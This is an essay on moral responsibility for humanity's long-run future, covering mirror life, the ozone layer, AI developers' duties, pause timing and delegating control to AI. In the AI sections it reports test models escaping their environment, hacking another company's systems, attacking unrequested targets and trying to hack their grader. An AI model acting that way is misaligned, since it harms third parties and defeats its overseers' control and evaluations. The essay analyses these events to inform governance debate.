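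Controlling the outcome also required enforcement. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned gases, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

Mirror life is an ongoing test. Many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and life uses almost entirely one form of each. Proteins, for example, consist of left-handed amino acids. Chemists can already make mirror-image molecules, some of which may be useful as drugs. A mirror bacterium would consist entirely of such molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes how a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* in December 2024 against making one, and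 published a 299-page technical report alongside the warning. They judged that the ability to make one was at least ten years away. Several had a long-term goal of making mirror organisms themselves until they worked through the dangers.

The immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov, who co-wrote the report, told AAI (2025), an association of immunologists, that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed". Agreement on principles has come easily. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, participants at a 2025 biotechnology conference signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But Britain's main research funder only added mirror life to its list of research that people could misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert,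 told The Biologist he was disappointed that a moratorium had not followed immediately.

In July 2026, nineteen months after the warning, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) were still urging American policymakers to move ahead with legislation and treaties in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. Specialists met again in Singapore that September, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. The danger remains uncertain because no one has observed a mirror organism. British scientific advisers have noted that its reversed structure might help it evade the immune system but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. In November, Nield (2026) still called such organisms hypothetical in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, but reported that researchers may now be able to detect them.

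The scientists warned while control was still easy, so they avoided the Collingridge dilemma. But their task is harder in another way, because Kalra and colleagues want to stop anyone, anywhere, from making mirror life. By contrast, the ozone layer would still have mostly recovered if one country in a hundred had gone on using CFCs as before, because the damage depends on total emissions. Suppose a hundred laboratories one day have the means to make mirror life, and each has a 99% chance of holding back over a decade. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is only about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰). Voluntary restraint by nearly everybody would not be enough, and governments would also have to control the supplies needed for such work.

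### Results that nobody planned

According to an old view, no one controls history. The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote in 1767 that nations stumble on institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Friedrich Engels similarly argued in an 1890 letter that each person's will obstructs everyone else's, and the result is something nobody willed.

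Someone who holds this view can fairly object that smallpox and the ozone layer are hand-picked successes. The WHO launched a campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955, four years before it took on smallpox, and gave up that goal in 1969. The successes also had unusual advantages. Smallpox infects only humans, its victims are easy to recognise, and the vaccine kept well in hot countries. A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, which made about a quarter of them, had the means to develop substitutes. People have no comparable advantages when they try to steer the development of religion, family life or the world economy.

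Still, people can sometimes control results that they did not plan. Nobody planned the damage to the ozone layer, but governments have largely stopped it. Ferguson and Engels are mostly right about how most things come about, but they do not show that governments could not prevent a particular disaster once they had noticed it. The premise about control is true of a limited range of outcomes, mainly definite dangers that a manageable number of organisations can remove. Many of the lasting losses that people can foresee are of this kind, so the two premises are true of some of the same outcomes.

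### How to divide the responsibility

The responsibility therefore belongs to parts of humanity, and they need some way of dividing it. Schulz points out that deriving individual duties from a collective one requires a scheme for distributing them, which raises its own moral questions.

List shows that people can be responsible for more than the difference each of them makes. Suppose that twelve councillors vote nine to three to leave the tank in the ground, and that the motion needed seven votes. It would still have passed if any one of the nine had changed sides, so none of them made a difference, and none would be responsible if responsibility required making one. List mentions a better test, which is whether a person's contribution was a necessary part of some set of contributions that was enough to produce the result. Any seven of the nine votes were enough, and each was necessary to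 its seven, so all nine councillors pass the test. Each is also more than a ninth to blame, because blame is not a fixed quantity divided among the people who share it.

Writers usually propose four grounds for giving someone a share of responsibility: power, knowledge, contribution and benefit. These grounds are easier to combine if we ask separately who should act and who should pay.

Who should act depends mainly on who has power and knowledge. This is close to Miller's capacity principle, with knowledge added. When some people have the knowledge and others have the power, as is often the case, those who know ought to tell those with power, who ought to listen and check what they are told. The scientists who published the warning about mirror life have done a good part of what their knowledge required. Research funders, suppliers of specialised chemicals and governments now have a greater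 duty because they have both that knowledge and the power to act.

Who contributed to a harm and who benefited from it mainly determine who should pay. Whoever is causing the harm also ought to stop. In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol divided the burden in roughly this way. China and India had used few CFCs, so they bore little responsibility for past damage to the ozone layer, but they could greatly affect its future because they were about to build refrigerators for a very large number of people. They would not join at their own expense. The rich countries, which had made most of the CFCs and benefited from using them, set up a fund to cover poorer countries' costs, with up to $240 million for the first three years if China and India took part. Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply. China and India both joined soon afterward.

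Benefit is the weakest of the four grounds. Someone who inherits money from a coal mine did not choose to warm the climate and is not to blame for it. But if the company that dug the mine no longer exists, it seems fairer to ask the heir to help pay for the damage than to ask a stranger who gained nothing. If nobody contributed to a threat or gained from it, as with an asteroid, those who can best afford the cost should pay.

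On this scheme, people's shares are very unequal. A health minister or the head of a large chemical company may have a heavy duty towards the long-run future. The farmer in Malawi has emitted very little carbon, has gained little from other people's emissions and has no say over what any laboratory makes. He may have a duty to vote for sensible people if he gets the chance, but beyond that his share is close to nothing, although he belongs to humanity as much as the minister does.

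## Responsibility for the decision to build more capable AI

The people who run, finance and staff the leading AI companies have a far larger share of responsibility than the farmer in Malawi. They decide what to build, and they know more about it than almost anyone else. Several have also written down what they think could go wrong, so we can ask how much that foresight counts against them when they keep building.

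### What the builders say they foresee

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25%. Such a catastrophe need not kill everyone, so his figure is not an estimate of the risk of extinction. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at every intellectual task, probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Elon Musk of xAI has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) collected these remarks in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so they had a reason to choose alarming remarks.

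In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). An example came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped from a test environment, reached the open internet and hacked into another company's systems (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

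The following week, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of AI systems improving faster than anyone could understand or control them. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this wording allowed so many people to sign. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but would rather have a plan ready than act in a panic, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI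 developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further and argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He gave two reasons. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and the July incident had shown what a large group of AI agents might do. The agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group with greater abilities could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

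Of the four dam keepers, these builders most resemble the one who gambled. They believe their work could end in disaster, they have a rough idea of the odds, and they go ahead. Their odds are much less reliable than his, since informed people's estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of more than 160. But Dorfman was no less to blame for the murder, even though he had no good grounds for thinking that his sugar was arsenic. If AI causes the kind of catastrophe they have described, the builders will not be able to say that nobody could have known.

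### Warning people and carrying on

Warning people of a danger sometimes fulfils most of one's duty to them. If a landlord tells his guests that the balcony is unsafe, they can stay off it. But if he tells the neighbours that his boiler may blow up the whole street and then lights it, he has done much less for them, because they cannot get out of the way. AI developers' warnings are more like the one about the boiler, since no one can opt out of a catastrophe that affects everyone. The neighbours can still ask the council to intervene, and a warning about AI is likewise useful mainly if it leads a government to act.

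It would be perverse to blame developers more for being candid. A company that never investigates what its systems might do is like the keeper who ignored the gauge, and one that investigates but hides the results also deprives other people of the chance to stop it. If a candid company, a careless one and a secretive one all build the same system, the candid one is least to blame, although its foreknowledge is the easiest to prove. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions that some readers took Amodei's essay for marketing before his company's share sale. Even if they were right about his motives, the July incident would still be evidence of danger, and he would still know about it.

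Zimmerman and Rosen would blame a builder only if he believed, all things considered, that building was wrong. On their view, an engineer who thinks her company ought to stop but stays for the salary is to blame, while a chief executive who sincerely thinks stopping would be worse is not. Guerrero's stricter principle is that someone who may be about to do serious harm ought to hold back. But this doesn't settle what the chief executive should do, because he thinks holding back may do serious harm too. Whether he is right to keep building depends on how good his reasons are.

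In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how people build the systems, and that the right choices can make it very small. He calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that people can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that safe development was impossible.

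If the size of the risk depends on the builders' choices, they have more control over it, so they are more responsible for it and should be very careful. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that good management can make the risk acceptable. Zvi grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that the same approach will be enough for superintelligence. Anthropic's promise to stop would be worth most if the company named in advance what finding would make it stop, and let someone outside the company judge whether that had happened. It has already agreed to give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, so it could ask them to make that judgment.

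### "If we stop, others will build it"

According to Scher and colleagues, Musk has indicated that he takes part in the race to superintelligence because it would happen even without him. This is the *replaceability argument*, that doing something is not wrong, or is less wrong, if someone else would do it anyway.

1. If this company stopped, others would build the same systems at about the same time.
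2. The outcome would then be no better than if the company had built them.
3. An act is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse than it would otherwise have been.

So the company does nothing wrong by building.

Jonathan Glover takes this kind of reasoning seriously in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He discusses a scientist who is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody took the job, but an equally competent person will take it if he refuses. It is hard to say what is wrong with this argument, especially for someone who judges acts by their consequences, even though it sounds like an excuse. Glover points out that the scientist may be overlooking side effects, such as the chance that his refusal might encourage others to refuse.

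The first premise is only roughly true of AI companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A single American company has closer rivals, so it would probably gain less time by stopping, but even a short delay helps if safety researchers can use it. The leading company also influences how fast the others go. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, and Zvi objects that when Anthropic races to set a good example, it encourages its rivals not only to follow the example but also to race.

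The premise can also be true because every developer relies on it. Suppose three companies each say that the other two would build superintelligence anyway. Each may be right, but only because the other two are using the same excuse. They are like the nine councillors who voted to leave the tank in the ground, none of whose votes changed the result.

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI paused parts of its training more than once and reportedly shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Rivals kept releasing models in the meantime, but the pauses could still prevent harm. The companies were partly worried that their own agents would break into other people's computers, and switching off one company's agents would not lead a rival's agents to carry out the same break-ins. A company therefore cannot excuse the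 harm its own system does when it escapes by appealing to replaceability, the argument that others would have built the technology anyway. At best, that argument excuses a company for making the technology arrive sooner, and pauses of a few weeks are too short to show whether others would have built it.

Withholding a product removes less of the danger than stopping work on it. Musk said in September that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. But the models that escaped in July were test models OpenAI was running itself, and one of them had not been released.

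Rivals sometimes copy restraint instead of exploiting it. When Amodei announced that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators, Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei calls such copying a "race to the top". The example is evidence against the first premise, but only weak evidence, because a company gives up far less by admitting evaluators than by stopping development.

Amodei does not need the second premise, since he thinks the outcome would be worse if Anthropic dropped out. That depends on how much a careful company reduces the risk if it wins and how much its entry hurries the others. Suppose two careless companies are racing, and the risk of catastrophe is 15% whichever wins. A careful company then joins, with a one-in-three chance of finishing first and a risk of only 10% if it does. Its entry lowers the overall risk to about 13.3%. But if the extra competition makes all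 three companies rush, and this adds two percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total is about 15.3%, and the careful company should have stayed out. No one knows the real figures. A company that relies on this argument ought to be looking for them, and to remember that it has a strong financial interest in the answer.

The third premise is false. Suppose someone leaves a bicycle unlocked in a bad neighbourhood, where a thief will take it by nightfall. A man who steals it at noon deprives the owner of only a few hours' use, but he is still responsible for the theft and still has to give the bicycle back, even though somebody else would have stolen it.

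A weaker and more plausible principle is that a person may sometimes take part in something bad to keep it from being worse. A prison doctor may be right to stay in a brutal prison if her successor would be a sadist. In 1973 Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who is offered work on chemical and biological weapons. George hates such weapons, but if he turns the job down, it will go to a man who will pursue the research more enthusiastically. Williams thought that George could reasonably refuse, because a person's commitments matter to what he should do. Even someone who thinks George should accept will expect him to slow the work when he can and to vote for a ban if anyone proposes one.

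The same test applies to AI companies. A company that says it builds only because others would has good reason to welcome a rule that stops every company. If its lobbyists fight every such rule, its excuse is probably insincere. The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* do better, since they asked for the means to slow everyone at once.

An engineer may also argue that she is easy to replace and that her contribution to the total risk is tiny. Glover has a good reply to the second point. He imagines a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. Later, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, so no villager can notice any one bandit's theft, but the villagers still go hungry. Glover concludes that small shares of harm have to count, however hard they are to notice. If an engineer's work raised the risk of extinction by one in a million, that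 would mean about 8,200 expected deaths among the 8.2 billion people now alive.

Her point about being replaceable is stronger, because her company could probably fill her post within a few months. But it could not replace all 1,171 signatories, who include several of the field's leading scientists. Engineers who think their companies are going too fast will achieve more by acting together, and signing a joint statement is an easy way to begin.

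### People who die waiting

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI will cure most diseases, every year of delay has victims, and they are as foreseeable as the victims of a disaster. A fair assessment of the decision to build more capable AI has to include them.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) argues in detail that building superintelligence may be worth even a large risk of human extinction. This surprised many people, because Bostrom is a philosopher who did much to make extinction an academic subject. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will die without it, and points out that 170,000 people die every day.

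A simple calculation shows what is at stake in waiting one year. It makes these assumptions:

- If the launch of superintelligence succeeds, it ends all deaths at once for everyone.
- If the launch fails, everyone dies at once.
- Every death counts equally, whatever the person's age and whatever the cause.
- Nothing else important happens during the year, and nobody else launches first.
- Only people now alive count.

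At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die in a year, out of some 8.2 billion. Waiting therefore costs 62 million lives. It saves 8.2 billion lives multiplied by however much the year's work reduces the risk of failure. The two are equal when the reduction is 62 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.75 percentage points. (The exact figure is a little lower, because some of those who die during the year would have died in a failed launch anyway. If a 10% risk remains after the wait, it is 0.68 points.)

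If the risk of extinction were 10%, the year's work would have to remove only one-thirteenth of it for the delay to be worthwhile. Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. If he is right and the risk is anywhere near 10%, waiting saves lives even among people now alive, including the sick. But for the sceptics who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12%, even removing the risk completely would justify a delay of at most about two months.

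By the same calculation, each further year of waiting is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least another 0.75 percentage points. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and each year of safety work removes a fixed share of what remains.

| Share of the remaining risk removed each year | Years worth waiting | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 20% |
| 10% | 10 | 7% |
| 50% | 4 | 1.25% |
| 90% | 2 | 0.2% |

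In the ten-year case, about 620 million people die during the wait, but the expected number of deaths from a failed launch falls by over a billion. The best delay is longest when research progresses fairly slowly, because researchers who learn quickly soon finish, and there is no point in waiting for researchers who learn almost nothing. Bostrom finds the same pattern in a more elaborate model, where the best delay is usually under ten years.

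Bostrom's most quoted figure is that launching superintelligence would increase a person's life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone is below 97%. He supposes that people now have 40 years left to live on average, and that they would have 1,400 if medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old (1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%). But this compares launching now with never launching. It also treats 1,400 more years of life as exactly 35 times as good as 40, and few people would accept a 97% chance of dying today for a 3% chance of living another 1,400 years. Bostrom adjusts for this later in the paper, which makes waiting more attractive.

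He also argues that the best time to pause is just after developers have a system capable enough to be dangerous and before they put it to general use. Researchers would learn fastest then, because they could study the actual system instead of guessing what it will be like. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei gives a similar reason for having changed his mind about slowing down. He thinks there was little to learn from the weak models of 2023, and compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. This is a good reason to time a pause carefully, but it assumes that people will recognise when a system has become dangerous, and that the system will stay contained while they study it, which OpenAI's test models did not.

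The result depends on the assumptions. If AI would prevent only half of all deaths, a year's wait breaks even at about 0.38 points. If deaths in old age count for less, the figure also falls. Bostrom rejects one argument for longer delays, which is that a person who reaches about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more of it. Part of his reason is that old people do not seem to agree. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month out of a year of life in exchange for excellent health.

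Counting future people makes the biggest difference. If humanity's survival means that 100 billion more people will live, and preventing their lives is as bad as causing that many deaths, the break-even point falls from 0.75 points to about 0.06, and a delay of decades could easily be worth it. Both assumptions are open to dispute, since the duty to ensure that future people exist is much less secure than the duty not to kill existing ones. But weaker assumptions would also support a longer wait. If the loss of all future generations were only as bad as the deaths of everyone alive, the break-even point would still fall by half.

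In *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately leaves out future people. He replied in a discussion of the paper that he would not argue that this is the correct view or the one he would endorse all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible one. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but it angers the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, who writes in *Full speed ahead!* that he fears people with power will quote the conclusion and forget the restriction.

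The calculation treats all deaths alike, though a developer who launches a lethal system kills people, while one who waits fails to save people. This difference mattered little for the vaccine, which lowered the risk for every child who received it. It matters more here because people face very different risks from waiting. A healthy 20-year-old has less than a 0.1% chance of dying this year, so she gains from a year's delay if it cuts the risk from AI by even 0.1 points. Someone so ill that she has a 10% chance of dying this year gains only if the delay cuts the risk from AI by 10 points. If the reduction is between those amounts, launching now improves the ill person's chances but worsens the 20-year-old's, and the developer would be endangering one person to save another. Bostrom recognises the conflict, and thinks that if we give priority to the worst off, we should go faster, since old,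 sick and poor people have less to lose. But many of them have grandchildren they would not want to endanger.

Pauses can also go wrong. Bostrom lists over a dozen ways, including research moving to less scrupulous countries, a temporary pause becoming a permanent ban, and governments building an oppressive apparatus to enforce it. Computer chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, making progress explosive when the pause ended. These risks are reasons to design a pause well, and can also be reasons not to attempt one if only a badly designed pause is possible.

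### Whether a successful launch would end the danger

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, rejects the calculation's assumption that superintelligence is safe once the launch has succeeded. He argues that general intelligence is dangerous to whoever has it, and that even a machine that shared its makers' aims would bring the danger with it.

Klotz's evidence comes from evolution. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years, some 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for billions. When an asteroid killed most species 66 million years ago, the survivors tended to be small animals that burrowed or would eat almost anything, and there is no sign that intelligence helped. A 2016 study found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. Humans have also invented nuclear weapons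 and learned to engineer viruses. Klotz uses the term *existential risk paradox* for the idea that general intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy that leads a species to threaten its own existence.

Klotz anticipates some of the objections. He accepts that past extinctions do not show how a cleverer species would fare, because no animal had ever been clever enough to stop an asteroid. NASA has since changed the orbit of one. He also warns against the naturalistic fallacy. Intelligence might be worth having for the sake of science, art and friendship even if it shortened a species' life.

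His comparison has more serious problems. He picks lineages that have lasted a very long time and observes that they are not intelligent. But nearly all extinct species were not intelligent either, so we can learn little from a list of survivors about whether it is safe to lack intelligence. He also compares a single species with whole families of species. Cyanobacteria are an awkward example of a harmless way of life, since some geologists think the oxygen they released helped freeze almost the entire planet, which would have endangered the cyanobacteria too.

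Humanity is the only remaining case, and it is still in progress, but it shows that a species can acquire the power to destroy itself before it has learned to control that power. It is unclear whether a superintelligent machine would repeat the pattern, since it might also be better at foreseeing the results of its actions. Klotz could reply that humans had more foresight than chimpanzees and still built the bombs.

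Klotz concludes that the people who want to build general intelligence should have to show that the risks are manageable, instead of leaving others to show that they are not. This seems right, even without the horseshoe crab example. Drug companies have to show that a new medicine is reasonably safe before they sell it, simply because other people will take it. Klotz accepts that this rule is not a ban, whereas Jonas's absolute prohibition on risking humanity's existence would be one for as long as the launch carried more than a negligible risk.

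### Whether the people at risk must agree

In Bostrom's comparison, a patient decides to have an operation. A surgeon who operated without asking him would be doing something seriously wrong, even if the odds were excellent. Haggstrom complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban, but that it is reasonable to require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

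People expose one another to some risks without asking. Airlines, for example, do not consult the owner of every house they fly over. But the risk to each house is minute, and nearly everyone benefits from air travel. If a plane crashes into a house, the owner or her family can claim compensation. Launching an AI system with a 10% risk of extinction would give each person on Earth a 10% chance of being killed, and if extinction followed, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

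A majority cannot normally consent for other people. If 60% of the patients on a ward voted for heart surgery, the surgeons would not be allowed to operate on the other 40%. But surgeons can treat patients separately, while superintelligence exists either for everybody or for nobody. When a decision cannot be divided up, a vote is usually the fairest method available. Even then, a majority may not do certain things to a minority, and exposing them to a large risk of death is plausibly one of them. Majority consent therefore looks like a minimum requirement. It would make a small risk much easier to justify, but it would not justify every risk.

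People who are dying could object that they have not consented to wait. If most voters are healthy, the sick may feel that the majority has voted to let them die. This is a serious objection and a reason not to wait longer than necessary. But a company that launches needs permission more than a government that delays, because the launch puts the rest of the world in new danger, while the delay leaves the sick in the danger they were already in.

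Bostrom might answer that his calculation shows what informed people would choose if asked, but that would still not be consent. A surgeon has to ask a conscious patient, and may not operate on the grounds that a sensible person would say yes. Haggstrom guesses that most people would think it absurd to risk an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, even at odds much better than Bostrom's. He offers no survey, which would be the obvious way to test this, and people's answers might change once they had thought about it or fallen ill.

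### Who should decide and who should answer

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, "and strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it, according to Scher and colleagues.

Scher and colleagues drafted an international agreement to put such a prohibition into effect. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states that banned training runs using more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitored any using more than 10²². Inspectors would track the specialised chips, and no one could keep more than 16 of the leading kind (or their equivalent), which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, outside a monitored building. The ban might last for decades. They admit that it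 would sacrifice some benefits of AI, give up America's lead and create some risk of authoritarian rule, and that the political will for it does not exist.

Most proposals for legislation in 2026 were milder. California already requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks. In November Amodei proposed that new legislation also include audits, evaluators working inside the companies, "speed limits" to stop AI from taking over its own improvement completely, and some way to control the pace of the whole field. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he had argued in September that companies should meanwhile agree on standards among themselves, because laws take time to pass. Some agreements between competitors would need the government's help to be legal.

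President Trump rejected a slowdown in September on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports. China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold China back. The White House set up a line for reporting AI incidents to China and backed outside evaluators in a voluntary accord with the leading companies. But it let the companies set the pace of AI development, and many of their leading figures had said that they could not slow down alone.

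Trump's reason is the replaceability argument on a larger scale, and has the same weaknesses. If each government races because the other would, each helps make the other's excuse true. A government also has less right to this excuse than a company, which cannot make its competitors stop. The American government could make every American company stop, and only it and the Chinese government could credibly offer each other a deal. If it made a serious offer and China refused, its excuse would be much stronger. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, and wants tighter restrictions on selling China chips, which will not make China more willing to agree.

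Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who is responsible for dealing with the risks of AI. The experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. They assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and the general public the most vulnerable.

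The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. The figure for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons, was 21.5%. These numbers are less alarming than they look because a loss of over $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, as did a million deaths. The damage that Amodei estimates a group of rogue agents might do to the internet would meet that definition.

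The finding about responsibility is hard to interpret because Saeri and colleagues define responsibility as a combination of who can deal with a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. Hart carefully separated these meanings. An expert who gave a regulator a high rating might have meant that it has the power to act, a duty to act, or both. A poll of experts also cannot settle a moral question, particularly one about what experts may do to everybody else. The experts' answer is still plausible, because developers and governments have most of the knowledge and power.

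Saeri and colleagues worry that the people who can reduce the risks have too little reason to try, because others will suffer the harm. This is true of most of the harms on their list, including fraud and unemployment, but less true of extinction, which would also kill the chief executives of AI companies. These executives have as much to lose as anyone else, but if the launch succeeds, they stand to gain fortunes and a place in history on top of the cures that everyone hopes for. So they may accept odds that most people would refuse.

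## Whether the steering can be handed to AI systems

People might try to escape their share of this responsibility by giving the job away. Suppose somebody builds an AI system that foresees the long-run effects of policies much better than any government can. If foresight and control make people responsible for the future, the system might seem to take over that responsibility:

1. Whoever can foresee and control an outcome that matters morally is responsible for it.
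2. An AI system could foresee the course of civilisation better than people can, and people could give it control.
3. When someone else can foresee and control an outcome better, the responsibility passes to them.

So people could hand over both the steering and the responsibility for it.

The first premise is the broad bridge principle, which is false. But the narrower principle also seems to support the argument, because it can excuse people when someone else is better placed to act.

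### When someone else foresees better

Suppose the dam keeper, who misses 20 out of every 100 dangerous rises in the river, buys a forecasting system that misses only 5. If he ignores its warning on a hunch that the weather will be fine, he is more to blame for the flood than he would have been without the system. He still has the duty to spare the villagers, but the system, like the surgeon's pill, changes what being careful involves.

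Suppose he hires a hydrologist and they agree that she will decide when to open the gate. This time some responsibility passes to her. If she floods the village through carelessness, she is to blame and he is not, provided he chose her sensibly and had no reason to doubt her. He still has to check her work and replace her if she starts drinking. If he gives the job to an unqualified nephew, both of them may be fully to blame for a flood.

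The hydrologist can take on part of the keeper's responsibility because she can accept a duty and answer for it. If the keeper had trained a dog to press the lever whenever the water rose, he would have delegated the work but kept all the responsibility. He would also keep all of it if he delegated the work to an AI system that cannot answer for what it does.

It would also be hard to know whether an AI system predicted the distant future better than people do. The keeper can test his system on a hundred floods, but nobody can check a forecast for 2326 until then. As with human forecasters, a good record on next year's events may be a poor guide to forecasts that far ahead. Even with a perfect forecast, someone would have to choose between a policy that leads to a rich, crowded world and one that leads to a poorer, quieter one. People who leave that choice to a machine are responsible for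 the aims they give it, or for letting it develop its own.

### Trustees and toads

A woman who leaves money in trust for her grandchildren also gives up control. She chooses the trustees and writes the terms, and the trustees owe duties to the grandchildren. If a trustee gambles the money away, the grandchildren can ask a court to remove him. She is responsible for choosing well, but she does not have to foresee every mistake, because others can correct the trustees after she dies.

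In 1935 Australian scientists imported about a hundred cane toads from Hawaii, hoping they would eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. They bred the toads and released thousands. The toads did little to control the beetles, poisoned native animals that tried to eat them and spread across much of northern Australia. The toads moved on their own, but that does not excuse the people who released them. Those people could not recall the toads, so they had to take any precautions before the release.

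An AI system would resemble a trustee only if people could inspect its work and remove it, however wise or well-meaning it was. They would also have to be able to remove it in practice. If a system ran the hospitals, the power stations and the payroll, and nobody still knew how to run them, people could hardly use a legal right to switch it off.

An irrevocable handover could still be right if every alternative were worse, just as it can be right to jump from a burning building. But it would not end anyone's responsibility. The people who made it would be responsible, through that one decision, for all the consequences they could have foreseen, and they would have no chance to correct it later.

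### Harms with nobody to blame

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described what he called the *responsibility gap*. A manufacturer can usually answer for a machine because it behaves as designed, and an operator can because he controls it. But a machine that learns from experience may act on rules that nobody wrote. Matthias argued that if its makers and operators cannot predict what it will do, they cannot fairly be blamed for it. He thought society had to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that no one will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

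Suppose a learning system operates the dam. From ten years of data, it learns to open the gate on certain evenings to save water, and one evening the released water drowns fifty people. The programmer did not write that rule, the keeper could not have closed the gate in time, and the machine does not seem like something people can blame. Robert Sparrow raised a similar problem in 2007 when he argued that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because someone must be able to answer for a war crime.

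The simplest reply is that developers know they are deploying something they cannot predict. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist describes training as creating an AI with "hard-to-predict emergent capabilities". He adds that nobody could clearly tell in advance at what stage of training particular abilities would appear. Like the gambling keeper, a company that has published this can hardly claim surprise as an excuse later.

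This reply works better against reckless developers than careful ones. Suppose mistakes by the human keepers of a country's dams kill ten people a year, and a learning system would reduce this to four. A government that installs it after thorough trials has done the right thing. If the system then causes a flood that no human keeper would have caused, and four people drown, perhaps nobody is to blame, just as nobody may be to blame when a good vaccine harms a child. But the victims' families still need someone to explain what happened, pay compensation and repair the system.

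Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that there are four responsibility gaps. People may be unable to find anyone to blame, to get an explanation from those who used the system, or to hold officials to account in public. Engineers and users may also lack what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call active responsibility, an awareness that preventing harm is their job. Looking for a culprit does not address this last gap, but an organisation can address it by designing its systems to respond to the reasons that matter to people and by making sure that an identifiable person understands each system and knows they are responsible for it.

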